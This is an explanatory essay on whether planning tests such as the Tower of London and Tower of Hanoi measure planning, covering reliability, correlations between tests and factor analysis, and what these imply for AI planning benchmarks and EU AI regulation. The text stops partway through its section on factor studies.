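# Measuring Strategic Planning in AI Systems: Lessons from Executive Function Testing

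## Planning tests and what it means for a test to be valid

Planning tests are sets of problems meant to show how well a person or machine can work out a series of actions that leads to a goal. Psychologists have used them since the 1980s with patients with brain injuries and with healthy children and adults. Computer scientists now write similar tests for AI systems, especially AI agents, which are language models that act over many steps using tools and feedback from their environment. A planning benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for these systems and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers treat the score as a measure of how well a system plans.

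That reading depends on how well the test measures the ability it is named for. If the test mostly measures something other than planning, a clinic may respond to a low score by building a patient's rehabilitation around the wrong weakness, and a company may rely on a high score to give an agent a job it cannot complete.

Regulators also depend on the label "planning". The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI means general-purpose AI) lists "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" among the possible sources of systemic risk from advanced models. The Code is voluntary, but the signatories on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the Code, a developer may treat a new model as no riskier than an older, accepted one if, among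 other conditions, the new model scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks. A model with that status needs no independent outside evaluation. If one of those benchmarks is called a planning test but mostly measures how well a model follows formatting instructions, a new model could score low on it and still plan better than its predecessor.

### What planning means

Planning means working out a sequence of actions toward a goal, and their consequences, before or while acting. Look-ahead, the part of planning that happens in the mind, means simulating future moves and the states they would produce before choosing one. *A novel index to measure pre‐planning in the Tower of London task* (Schumacher, Rahm and colleagues, 2025) explains that people need look-ahead whenever no single step reaches the goal and they have to find the steps in between.

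The words "or while acting" affect how planning should be measured. *Two Markov Solution Process Models for the Assessment of Planning* (Brancaccio, de Chiusole and colleagues, 2025) compares two mathematical models of how people solve a puzzle of this kind. In the first, the solver plans the whole sequence of moves before making any of them. In the second, the solver alternates between thinking and moving throughout. The first model was a better fit for people aged 14 and over, and the second for children aged four to eight. Those children were planning too, but a score that counts only the thinking time before the first move would miss much of their planning.

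Strategic planning is planning over a long horizon with competing goals, limited resources, uncertainty or other agents who respond. A firm that enters a market against rivals plans strategically, while a person who solves a puzzle with every piece visible and no opponent does not.

Psychologists usually classify planning as an executive function, one of the mental processes that direct other processes toward a goal. Other executive functions include inhibition (holding back a tempting response), updating working memory (replacing what one holds in mind as the situation changes), and switching between tasks or rules. People need executive functions most in new or complex situations, where they have no habit to rely on. Schumacher and colleagues note that theorists have treated planning as the prototypical executive function, which helps explain why planning puzzles so often serve as general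 tests of executive function.

### The tower tests

The best-known puzzle of this kind is the Tower of London. Tim Shallice, a psychologist at University College London, devised it in 1982 to study planning deficits in patients with damage to the frontal lobes, the front part of the brain. According to *Performance of Humans vs. Exploration Algorithms on the Tower of London Test* (Fimbel, Lauzon and Rainville, 2009), he theorised that such damage impairs a supervisory system that selects actions when routine ones won't work. The original test had twelve problems of two to five moves, and Shallice expected patients to have trouble with those that took four or more. He took the idea for both the theory and the puzzle from an early AI problem-solving program.

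The test uses three balls of different colours and three pegs of different heights. The tallest peg holds three balls, the middle one two and the shortest one. The solver sees a starting arrangement and a goal arrangement, and has to turn the first into the second in as few moves as possible. Each move takes the top ball from one peg and puts it on another peg that has room.

Here is a problem that takes three moves:

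| | Left peg (holds three) | Middle peg (holds two) | Right peg (holds one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | green, with red on top | blue | empty |
| After move 1 | green | blue | red |
| After move 2 | empty | blue, with green on top | red |
| After move 3 (goal) | red | blue, with green on top | empty |

At the start, only the green ball is on the wrong peg. Red is already on the left peg, where it has to finish, but it sits on top of green and blocks it. The solver must therefore move red off its correct peg, which leaves two balls on the wrong pegs instead of one. All four legal first moves have this effect, so a solver who judges moves by how close the result looks to the goal has no basis for choosing among them. *Tower of London Task (ToL)*, a guide from the testing software company Millisecond, describes this feature as central to the puzzle: the solver has to break the problem into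 subgoals, some of which seem to lead away from the goal.

A person also has to look ahead to decide where to put red temporarily. Red could go on top of blue instead of on the right peg. But that fills the middle peg, so green has to go to the right peg, red back to the left, and then green to the middle. This puts the balls in the correct positions, but takes four moves. Schumacher and colleagues used a computerised version with 24 problems of four to six moves and a limit of one minute each. In this version, a solution with even one extra move counts as incorrect, so accuracy is the number of problems that a person solves in the minimum number of moves. The software also records the time before the first move, usually taken as planning time, and the time from the first move until the end.

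The Tower of London is an adaptation of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle the French mathematician Édouard Lucas invented in 1883. Lucas's puzzle has three pegs and a set of discs of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. The largest disc cannot move until all the others are on the spare peg, so the solver has to solve the puzzle for the smaller discs, move the largest disc, and then solve the smaller puzzle again to put the others back on top. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one. Three discs take 7 moves, four take 15, and ten take 1,023.

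This growth can overstate how much planning a problem requires. A person who has learned the rule in the last paragraph can apply it to any number of discs, so solving a ten-disc problem then takes patience and keeping track of the moves more than looking ahead. The Tower of London varies the start and the goal from problem to problem, which makes a single rule harder to apply. But Fimbel and colleagues count only 36 possible arrangements of the balls and 1,296 pairs of start and goal, and no pair needs more than eight moves.

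### Construct validity

Planning ability is a construct, an attribute that researchers cannot observe directly and instead infer from test scores. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a task and a metric, which together stand for a phenomenon. The same division fits the Tower of London, where the task is moving balls, the metric is the share of problems solved in the fewest moves, and the phenomenon is planning.

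A system can get a perfect score on a planning test without any look-ahead. This test has only 1,296 possible problems, so a programmer could store the answer to each one in a table. Fimbel and colleagues describe a program that looks up solutions this way and is unaffected by the difficulty of the problem. Human patients haven't memorized such a table, but a language model's training text may include a great many puzzles and their solutions, so a test that works tolerably well for people can fail for a model.

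What a test measures can also change while people are taking it. Fimbel and colleagues gave 30 young adults 35 Tower of London problems, ordered from shortest to longest. Up to five moves, solution times rose steeply with each extra move, much like those of a search program that stores only the path it is currently exploring. From five to eight moves, the times did not rise significantly, although such a program's work would keep roughly tripling with each move. Fimbel and colleagues favour the explanation that participants had learned better strategies from the earlier problems. Because the long problems always came last, the experiment cannot separate the effects of practice from those of difficulty. If this explanation is right, the longest problems measured learning as well as planning.

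The choice of metric can also weaken a planning test's validity. Brancaccio and colleagues warn that accuracy and planning time, the time before the first move, may not reflect the same construct, and the evidence on age supports them. Accuracy rises steadily through childhood and reaches adult levels at about age 14. Planning time increases with age in some studies and decreases in others, so it is unclear whether a longer pause indicates better planning.

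AI benchmark developers often leave open whether their tests measure what they are meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity.

### Correlation and reliability

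Most of the evidence on validity consists of correlations. A correlation coefficient, written *r*, describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring it gives the shared variance, the proportion of the spread in one set of scores that the other set can account for. If people's scores on the Tower of London and the Tower of Hanoi correlated at 0.5, the shared variance would be 0.25, and three quarters of the variation in scores on one puzzle would be unexplained by scores on the other.

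Reliability is how consistent a score is across repeated measurements. For the Tower of London, researchers usually assess it by giving the same people the test twice and comparing the results. Schumacher and colleagues report that most studies found moderate or adequate reliability for accuracy, though a few found it low. Planning and execution times were less reliable, with values no higher than 0.50 in two small studies of young adults. This is partly because the test relies on unfamiliar problems to measure executive function, and the problems are familiar the second time.

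Schumacher and colleagues tried to fix the timing measure by dividing the time before the first move by the total solution time. Somebody who thinks for 12 seconds and then moves for 8 gets an index of 60%. If familiarity halves both times at the next session, the index is still 60%, even though the raw planning time drops from 12 seconds to 6. Among 179 healthy young adults who took the test twice, the index was more stable than either time on its own.

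Noise in a test also limits how strongly it can correlate with any other test. In classical test theory, the highest expected correlation between two tests is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two tests with reliabilities of 0.5 would correlate at about 0.5 at most, even if they measured the same ability. A weak correlation between two planning tests may therefore mean that they measure different things, or only that they are unreliable. Researchers need to know the reliabilities before they can conclude that the tests measure different things.

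### Convergent, discriminant and predictive validity

Convergent validity is evidence that different tests of the same construct agree. If the Tower of London and the Tower of Hanoi both measure planning, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Schumacher and colleagues cite such a result for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. People who spent a larger share of their Sokoban time thinking before they moved also solved more Tower of London problems. Developers of AI benchmarks often skip this check. Only 35% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared the new benchmark with others for similar phenomena.

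Agreement between two tests does not establish that they measure planning, because both scores may depend on another ability. Both towers require the solver to keep an imagined arrangement of pieces in mind, so a good working memory could raise both scores. Discriminant validity is evidence that a test does not merely track some other construct. If the Tower of London correlated as strongly with a plain memory test as with the Tower of Hanoi, it would be hard to defend calling it a planning test. Brancaccio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether the puzzle measures high-level control of thought or reflects simpler step-by-step procedure or working memory. The general problem of one task score mixing several abilities is called task impurity.

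Comparisons between patients and healthy people do not settle that dispute, though clinicians rely heavily on them. Schumacher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 24 such comparisons on tower-type puzzles, in which the groups differed in accuracy by an average of 1.43 standard deviations. This large gap shows that the puzzles measure some ability that illness damages, but not that the ability is planning. Millisecond's list of conditions that tend to lower Tower of London scores includes schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease, eating disorders and autism. With so many conditions affecting scores, the test could be detecting attention problems or general slowing in several of them.

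Predictive validity is evidence that test scores predict performance outside the test. The number of tower problems a stroke patient solves should help predict how well the patient will run a household or return to work. An AI agent's benchmark score should help predict how well it will do on the project it is given next month. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* has a similar requirement, external validity, which means that evaluation results must be a suitable proxy for a model's behaviour outside the evaluation. It also requires reproducibility and internal validity. Its list does not include construct validity, although its definition of internal validity partly covers it by mentioning control of confounding variables.

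Evaluators have found external validity hard to achieve. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication in models released up to mid-2025, and found that none had high external validity. It argues that responsible researchers may never achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties, because a realistic test would itself be hazardous. Most uses of planning don't pose this problem, so evaluators can check whether an agent's planning score agrees with its record on ordinary work.

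## Do human planning tests agree with one another?

Human planning tests mostly do not agree with one another. Scores on the Tower of London and the Tower of Hanoi, two puzzles of nearly the same design, correlate weakly in some studies and fairly well in others. Scores on planning tests that look less alike hardly correlate at all. Noisy scores could explain much of the disagreement between the two tower puzzles, but even allowing for noise, the other tests do not measure a single ability.

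### Three planning tests, two samples

*Rethinking planning metrics* (Cunningham, Bavelier and Green, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. The researchers gave people the Tower of London, the Zoo Map test and a set of Traveling Salesperson Problems, then repeated the study with a second sample, this time pre-registering their plan (putting it on record in advance). Psychologists already used all three tasks to measure planning, but the researchers report that nobody had checked whether people who do well on one also do well on the others.

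A companion paper, *Evaluating planning through play* (Cunningham, Bavelier and Green, 2025), describes how 67 of the participants, all undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, took the tests. The Tower of London test had 12 problems, with up to three attempts at each. Students earned three points for solving a problem on the first attempt, two on the second and one on the third, for a maximum of 36. A student who plans badly but learns from a failed attempt can therefore still earn a fair number of points.

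The Zoo Map test is a route-planning exercise that clinicians use with children and with adults who have neurological disorders. The test-taker gets a map of a zoo, eight places to visit and some rules about which paths are open. Only four orders of visiting the places obey the rules. The score, from 0 to 8, is the number of places the test-taker visits in one of those orders.

Traveling Salesperson Problems come from computer science, where programmers use them to test route-finding algorithms. The student sees a scatter of dots and tries to draw the shortest line that passes through each dot once without crossing itself. There were 14 problems, half with 10 dots and half with 20, and the score was the average line length. Because many students skipped dots or crossed their own lines, the researchers added penalties to the length, which most earlier studies had not done. The score therefore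 depends on following the rules as well as on finding short routes.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the correlations between the three tests were "negligible and unstable between samples". They conclude that the tests very likely do not measure the same skill, and urge caution in using any of them alone to measure planning. The tests also had poor discriminant validity, since scores on a planning test often correlated more strongly with tests of other abilities than with the other planning tests.

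The instability adds little to the case, because in a sample of 67 people chance alone can easily move a true correlation of zero to 0.24 or −0.24, so coefficients near zero will differ from one sample to the next. An earlier conference poster, *Minimal Correlations Found between Multidisciplinary Metrics of Planning and Planning Related Games* (Cunningham, Green and Bavelier, 2023), reported little or no correlation among three planning tests in 70 people. It can't safely be counted as a third sample, because many of those people may be the same students.

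A more serious objection is that the salesperson task may not belong in the comparison. Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes* that people solve the classic version mainly by perception. They see the dots as clusters, sketch a route through the clusters and then refine it, and it is unclear how much forward planning this involves. If that is right, two of the three correlations compare a planning test with a largely perceptual one, so they would be expected to be low. The objection does not apply to the third correlation, between the Tower of London and the Zoo Map test.

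### Planning games

Cunningham and colleagues suspected that the standard tests were part of the problem. Puzzles like the towers are artificial and tightly constrained, while tests modelled on errands can depend too much on the details of one imaginary town. As a middle ground, the companion paper used small commercial video games that a beginner can learn in minutes. The 67 students took about two hours of cognitive tests on one day and played five games on another day, at most ten days later.

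Four of the games seemed to need planning. In Factory Balls, the player copies a pattern onto a white ball by dipping it in paint and covering parts of it with objects such as a belt or a hat. Each coat hides the one before, so the order matters. In Grabbot, the player pushes and pulls blocks onto target squares. In Human Resource Machine, the player arranges commands into a small program that sorts items. In Robot.Start, a robot slides until it hits something, and the player has to find a series of stops that leads to the exit. Each student's score on a game was the highest level they completed in 12 minutes.

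The fifth game, Music Line, was a control. A square moves along a narrow path, and the player presses the space bar to turn it at each corner. The path appears only moments in advance, so success depends on quick reactions rather than planning. The score was the longest run of correct turns in eight minutes.

The researchers correlated the students' rankings on the different tasks and judged the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For a sample of this size, they took a correlation weaker than 0.17 as evidence of no relation, one stronger than 0.31 as evidence of a relation, and anything in between as inconclusive.

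| | Factory Balls | Grabbot | Human Resource Machine | Robot.Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbot | 0.31 | | | |
| Human Resource Machine | 0.28 | 0.15 | | |
| Robot.Start | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.42 | |
| Tower of London | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Zoo Map | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Traveling Salesperson | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Music Line (control) | −0.21 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The six correlations between planning games average about 0.27, compared with 0.11 for the twelve correlations between a game and a standard planning test. As Cunningham and colleagues had predicted, the games agreed with one another better than the standard tests did. But a correlation of 0.27 means that two games share about 7% of their variance. The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect a shared variance of about 25%, or a correlation of 0.5, and no pair of games correlated that strongly.

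Only one pair of games, Human Resource Machine and Robot.Start, passed the upper threshold, with a correlation of 0.42. These are also the two games that correlated positively with Music Line, at 0.23 and 0.38. Cunningham and colleagues infer that both games depend heavily on processing speed, and that this explains their correlation more than planning does. The scoring may also contribute to the correlation, since counting levels completed in 12 minutes rewards working fast.

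The published figures only partly support that inference. Using partial correlation to remove the contribution of Music Line scores lowers the 0.42 only to about 0.37. Music Line is one short game and surely a noisy measure of speed, so speed probably contributes more than that. Still, most of the agreement between the two games remains unexplained, and some of it could be due to planning.

The researchers trusted Factory Balls and Grabbot more because neither seemed to depend on speed. The correlation between the two is 0.31, which only just reaches the upper threshold, and with 67 students the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.51. The correlation between Factory Balls and the control game is −0.21, which is unresolved under the paper's own rule, although the paper's text describes the two as unrelated.

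Factory Balls also has a discriminant validity problem. Its strongest correlation, 0.40, is with a paper-folding test, in which people imagine where the holes will be when a punched sheet is unfolded. Cunningham and colleagues see this as the spatial side of planning, but the result would be just as likely if Factory Balls were a test of spatial reasoning. They also welcome both games' weak correlations with fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and creativity, arguing that planning draws on simpler skills. That view is reasonable, but it makes the claim that the games measure planning hard to refute, because a correlation with speed counts against a game while a correlation with reasoning counts in its favour.

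There is therefore little evidence that the games measure a more unified planning construct. Students played all four in one session, with the same time limit and the same kind of score, and these shared conditions could produce weak correlations even between unrelated skills. The researchers did rule out one common cause, experience with video games, because the hours students usually spent gaming had little or no relation to their scores.

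The Tower of London, the best-known planning test, correlates at only 0.10 with the game Factory Balls and 0.12 with Grabbot. If those games measure planning, the Tower of London barely does. By contrast, *What ”Exactly” Describes Planning in a Math Game-Based Assessment?* (2025) reports convergent validity between the Tower of London and a game about fractions. But scores on that game also correlated with mathematical knowledge, which is a reason to doubt that it measures planning specifically.

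### The Tower of London and the Tower of Hanoi

The tests above use tasks that look as different as painting a ball and touring a zoo, so one could argue that they were never likely to agree. There is more reason to expect agreement between the Tower of Hanoi and the Tower of London, because their designs are so similar that researchers long treated them as interchangeable.

Correlations between the Tower of Hanoi and the Tower of London vary widely across studies. *A Tale of Two Towers* (Sheehan, 2015), a master's thesis at the University of Victoria, reviews the studies in which the same people took both tests. Zook, DeLosh and Davis (2004) found a correlation of 0.27, and Welsh, Satterlee-Cartmell and Stine (1999) found 0.37. Humes and colleagues (1997) also found only a modest correlation. Satterlee-Cartmell (1997) used a longer, 30-problem Tower of London and obtained 0.60, which still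 leaves 64% of the variation in one score unexplained by the other.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers give the tests. In the Tower of London, they tell people to finish in a set number of moves and as quickly as possible, which may push some people to start moving before they have a plan. The instructions for the classic Tower of Hanoi do not mention a number of moves.

Tower problems that take the same number of moves can also differ in difficulty, so two tower tests matched only on moves may be far from equally hard. It is obvious which piece has to go into place first when the goal is a single stack, but not when the goal has one piece on each peg. Sheehan cites a 1981 experiment by Klahr and Robinson in which most five-year-olds could give perfect six-move plans for single-stack goals, but only about a third could reliably solve three-move problems whose goal had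 one piece on each peg.

Bull, Espy and Senn's *A comparison of performance on the Towers of London and Hanoi* (2004) examined which abilities besides planning young children use on each tower. A separate group took each tower, and both groups took the same additional tests. This design avoids practice effects but cannot yield a correlation between the towers. According to Sheehan's summary, the ability to switch between rules mattered more on both towers as problems required more moves that seem to lead away from the goal, while inhibition was related to the harder Tower of London problems but not to the Tower of Hanoi. If so, even two puzzles this similar measure planning mixed with different other abilities, a problem called task impurity.

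Attempts to make the towers more alike have had some success. Welsh and colleagues (2000) evened out features such as the number of trials and found a correlation of 0.66. Sheehan went further, testing 29 preschoolers aged three to five on touch-screen versions of both towers. Monkeys of three sizes replaced the discs, and squirrels of three colours replaced the balls. Sheehan used the same instructions and cut-offs for both towers, and matched the problems on the number of moves and on how many of those moves lead away from the goal. The two scores correlated strongly, and more strongly on the complex problems. Sheehan concludes that the towers are interchangeable for this age group when researchers equalise them.

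A sample of 29 children is very small for that conclusion. Even an observed correlation of 0.7 would be consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.85. The correlation's strength also depended on whether children completed the tasks or quit, usually out of boredom, and those who quit differed in sustained attention.

Making two puzzles more alike weakens their correlation as evidence of convergent validity, because the correlation increasingly reflects reliability. Sheehan's two tower puzzles were alike in nearly every way, and both correlated highly with a test of visuospatial working memory, so memory could account for some of their agreement.

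### How much can unreliable scores explain?

The main defence of the planning tests is that they are too noisy to correlate well, even if they all measure planning. The ceiling that classical test theory puts on correlations is one case of a more general formula, which makes it possible to check how far this defence goes:

*r*<sub>observed</sub> = *r*<sub>true</sub> × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

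where *r*<sub>true</sub> is the correlation the two tests would have if neither contained any error. Psychologists call the shrinkage attenuation.

In *Individual differences in cognitive planning on the Tower of Hanoi task*, Bishop, Aamodt-Leaper and colleagues (2001) tested 238 children aged 7 to 15 and retested 45 of them after 30 to 40 days. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.5, which is low reliability for a psychological test. Bishop and colleagues doubt that familiarity with the puzzle caused the low correlation, because the children did not improve on the second test.

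The Tower of London has better reliability figures, though they vary. According to *Epidemiology of body dysmorphic disorder among adolescents*, Köstering and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between young adults' accuracy scores on tests a week apart. It also cites a range of 0.33 to 0.60 for Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how closely scores on the problems within one sitting agree. *Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and behavioural planning deficiencies in South African primary school children* gives an alpha of 0.69 for a 12-problem version, and 0.72 from comparing one half of the test with the other.

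With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.74, the product is 0.37 and its square root is about 0.61. Two towers that measured exactly the same ability would thus still correlate at about 0.61. The reliabilities come from different age groups and different intervals, so the result is only a rough guide, but it changes how the tower studies look. Dividing each observed correlation by 0.61 gives an estimate of the true one:

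| Study | Observed correlation | Estimated true correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Zook and colleagues (2004) | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Welsh and colleagues (1999) | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Satterlee-Cartmell (1997) | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Welsh and colleagues (2000) | 0.66 | 1.09 |

No true correlation can exceed 1, so either the tests in the last row's study were more reliable than assumed here, or chance raised the result. The defence is therefore a good one for the towers. The two puzzles share between a fifth and nearly all of their true variance, depending on the study.

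The defence is weaker for the Tower of London and the Zoo Map test. A Zoo Map score comes from a single map, so someone who misreads one rule could lose several points, and the test's reliability may be poor. But even if its reliability were only 0.2 and the Tower of London's were 0.74, two tests of the same ability would correlate at about 0.38. The correlation would fall below 0.17, the mini game study's cut-off for "no relation", only if the Zoo Map's reliability were under 0.04, meaning that almost all the variation in its scores was noise.

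A partial overlap is much harder to rule out. If the true correlation between the two tests were 0.5 and the Zoo Map's reliability were again 0.2, the expected observed correlation would be about 0.19. A study of 67 people could not reliably distinguish that from zero. Cunningham and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence that the tests are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that they have nothing in common.

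Researchers studying attention have already tested the same defence more rigorously. The Psychonomic Society's *How attentional control got too much attention* describes a reanalysis of several datasets from tasks meant to measure attentional control. The researchers used statistical models to remove measurement error and account for people trading accuracy for speed. Even then, they found no coherent common factor. Planning tests could turn out differently, but this result shows that correcting for noise does not always reveal an underlying ability.

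### Who takes the tests

Another defence is that the people in the samples may have been too similar in ability. When a group's abilities are close, small errors can change who comes out ahead, and correlations shrink. Statisticians call this restriction of range. For example, height and success at basketball correlate less among professional players than in the general population, because nearly all professionals are tall. The 67 Wisconsin students averaged 18.6 years of age, and all had met the entry requirements of the same university.

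Restriction of range weakens correlations but rarely eliminates them. If scores on one of two tests were spread 1.5 times as widely in the general population as among students, the usual correction would raise a correlation of 0.30 among the students to about 0.43, but one of 0.10 to only 0.15. The students also differed enough for other correlations to appear, including the 0.40 between Factory Balls and paper folding. A general lack of variation among them therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although their planning scores in particular may have varied little.

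Samples of children can have the opposite bias. Older children tend to do better on almost any mental test, so scores on two tests can correlate in a mixed-age group simply because both rise with age. Sheehan's preschoolers ranged from three to five, ages at which these abilities change quickly, so age may explain some of the agreement between the tower tests.

A larger study has found more agreement. Lin and Ma (2024), in *The Cognitive Components of Complex Planning*, gave nine tasks to 476 people online. Three involved planning: Four-in-a-Row (a two-player game similar to tic-tac-toe) and two simpler tasks. The other six included a test of abstract reasoning with patterns, a mental rotation test, memory tests and a card-sorting task. Lin and Ma found moderate correlations across most of the measures. But because these correlations were not limited to the planning tasks, they may reflect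 something that most mental tests share. Agreement among the planning tasks would be evidence of a separate planning ability only if they correlated more strongly with one another than with the other six tasks.

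## What else human planning tests measure: factor studies

Planning tests can disagree even if they all depend on planning, because each score also reflects other abilities. Psychologists try to separate these abilities with a statistical method called factor analysis. In the best-known study, inhibition, the ability to hold back a tempting response, predicted people's scores on the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers concluded that the puzzle, as psychologists usually give it, should not count as a planning task. Later studies weaken that conclusion by raising doubts about whether inhibition is a single ability.

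### Task impurity

Task impurity, the mixing of several abilities in one score, affects every executive test because executive functions work by directing other processes. A person taking the Tower of London has to see the balls, follow the rules, remember the goal and operate a mouse as well as plan. Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* that a low score on an executive test does not necessarily mean a person's executive functions are poor.

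The table shows how the differences between people's scores on one tower test might break down. The percentages are invented.

| Source of the differences | Share of the variation in scores (invented) |
|---|---|
| Planning | 30% |
| Other executive processes, such as holding back a tempting move | 25% |
| Non-executive processes, such as spatial vision and skill with a mouse | 20% |
| Random error, such as a lapse of attention or a lucky guess | 25% |

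This test would have a reliability of 0.75, because everything except the random error would affect each person's score the same way at the next session. That is respectable, even though planning accounts for less than a third of the variation in scores. Adding more problems would reduce the random error, but planning would still be mixed with the other abilities in the same proportions.

Suppose a second planning test has the same breakdown, and the sources vary independently. If the two tests have only planning in common, their scores will correlate at 0.30. If they also draw on the same other executive processes, the correlation will rise to 0.55, although neither test measures planning any better.

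Researchers cannot estimate these shares from a single task. Giving the task twice shows how much of the score is random error, but not how much of the rest comes from planning, because good planners and people with good spatial vision will do well both times.

### How factor analysis works

A factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from what several scores have in common. To measure inhibition, they give the same people several tasks that all require it but otherwise differ as much as possible. Miyake and colleagues used three. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word such as "blue" printed in red and have to name the ink colour instead of reading the word. In the antisaccade task, they have to avoid looking at a flash on one side of the screen, or they will miss an arrow that appears briefly on the other side. In the stop-signal task, they sort words into categories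 as fast as they can, but must not respond if they hear a tone. The first task requires holding back a spoken word, the second an eye movement and the third a key press. If the same people do well on all three, inhibition is a more likely reason than skill at speaking or moving the eyes.

The correlation between a task and the factor is the task's loading. If the factor is all that the tasks share, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. Three tasks give three correlations, which are enough to work out three loadings:

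loading of task 1, squared = (*r*<sub>12</sub> × *r*<sub>13</sub>) ÷ *r*<sub>23</sub>

where *r*<sub>12</sub> is the correlation between tasks 1 and 2, and so on. In the data of Miyake and colleagues, antisaccade scores correlated at 0.19 with stop-signal scores and at 0.20 with Stroop scores, and the last two correlated at 0.18. The squared loading of the antisaccade task is then (0.19 × 0.20) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.21. By this rough calculation, the shared factor explains 21% of the variation in antisaccade scores, and the other 79% comes from error and from abilities that the other two tasks do not need. A single task provides no correlation to start from. Two tasks provide one correlation, which is not enough to work out two loadings.

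Factor analysis removes only what the tasks do not share. A factor drawn from three tower puzzles would include spatial ability along with any planning, because all three puzzles need both. Researchers must also choose a name for the factor by considering what the tasks have in common, whether the scores come from people or AI models.

### Inhibition and the Tower of Hanoi

Miyake and colleagues gave 137 students at the University of Colorado nine simple tasks, three each for inhibition, updating and switching. In one updating task, letters appeared one at a time, and students had to recall the last four without knowing when the list would end. In one switching task, they went down a list of numbers, alternately adding 3 and subtracting 3. The researchers left planning out because they considered it a more complex function that would be harder to define precisely.

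No two of the nine tasks correlated above 0.34, but a model with three correlated factors fitted the data well. Switching and inhibition correlated at 0.42, switching and updating at 0.56, and updating and inhibition at 0.63. Models with a single factor or three unrelated factors fitted significantly worse. Miyake and colleagues concluded that the three functions are separate but have something in common.

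The evidence that updating and inhibition are separate was weak. The 95% confidence interval for their correlation ran from 0.30 to 0.96. Treating them as one factor worsened the model's fit by 4.00 on the chi-squared statistic, just above the 3.84 threshold for significance.

The students also solved two four-disc Tower of Hanoi problems, each requiring at least 15 moves. They took an average of 46 moves across the two problems, compared with the minimum of 30. Inhibition predicted the number of moves, with a standardised coefficient of 0.37, and adding updating and switching did not significantly improve the prediction. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, another classic executive test, depended on switching instead. Its correlation with the Tower of Hanoi was −0.02.

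Miyake and colleagues attribute the result to how people solve the puzzle. A solver can break the problem into smaller towers and keep a list of subgoals in mind, which takes planning. But most people who get no advice on strategy make the move that brings the discs visibly closer to the goal. This works until the right move seems to lead away from the goal, when the solver has to resist the more attractive one.

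The students' mistakes fit this explanation. In the shortest solutions, 33% of the moves temporarily blocked a peg that another disc needed, but 68% of the students' first errors came at those points. Moves in the opposite direction from a disc's final position made up 26% of the solutions and accounted for 55% of first errors. (Some moves were of both kinds.)

Miyake and colleagues therefore argue that the Tower of Hanoi should not count as a planning task when people are free to choose their strategy, and that the same may be true of the Tower of London. They add that solving the puzzle might depend more on updating if people used the subgoal strategy. On this account, the same puzzle can measure different abilities in people who use different strategies.

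The findings do not fully support the argument. A coefficient of 0.37 means inhibition explained about 14% of the variation in tower scores. The study had no separate measure of planning, so it cannot show whether planning explains any of the remaining 86%. Students who made the wrong move may also have failed to look ahead, rather than failed to inhibit a tempting move. To resist such a move, a solver first has to realise that it leads to trouble, which may require looking ahead.

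### The same question for the Tower of London

Huizinga, Dolan and van der Molen (2006), in *Age-related change in executive function*, tested 384 people in four groups, aged about 7, 11, 15 and 21. Each person took three tasks each for working memory, switching and inhibition, and a Tower of London test with 15 problems of four to six moves. The researchers found factors for working memory and switching, but not for inhibition. Correlations between the three inhibition tasks ranged from −0.12 to 0.35, so the researchers treated each task as a separate measure.

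Among the 21-year-olds, only the Stroop task predicted how many tower problems people solved in the fewest moves. People with faster Stroop responses tended to solve more problems this way, and the coefficient had an absolute value of 0.44. Huizinga and colleagues regard this as largely consistent with the Tower of Hanoi result, but the other two inhibition tasks did not predict tower scores, which weakens the agreement. This version of the Stroop task required people to respond to one colour of face only when it was upright and to another only when it was upside down. Remembering both rules may have mattered as much as holding back a response.

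The researchers could not calculate dependable confidence intervals for the younger groups, so the study supports few conclusions about them. They also found no reasonable model for two other tower scores, the number of extra moves and the planning time. The abilities that help people find perfect solutions may therefore not explain how long they think before moving.

Results from the card-sorting test also suggest that small changes in procedure matter. In Huizinga and colleagues' study, errors on the test depended on working memory rather than switching. They suggest that the instructions may explain this difference, since Miyake and colleagues had warned their students that the sorting rule would change.

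### How well the factors hold up

*The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues, 2018) reviewed factor studies of executive function covering 46 samples and 9,756 people. The original researchers had accepted models with one to five factors. For four samples, they chose a nested model, in which every task loads on one general factor, and updating and switching tasks also load on their own separate factors. This model has no separate inhibition factor because the general factor already accounts for what the inhibition tasks share.

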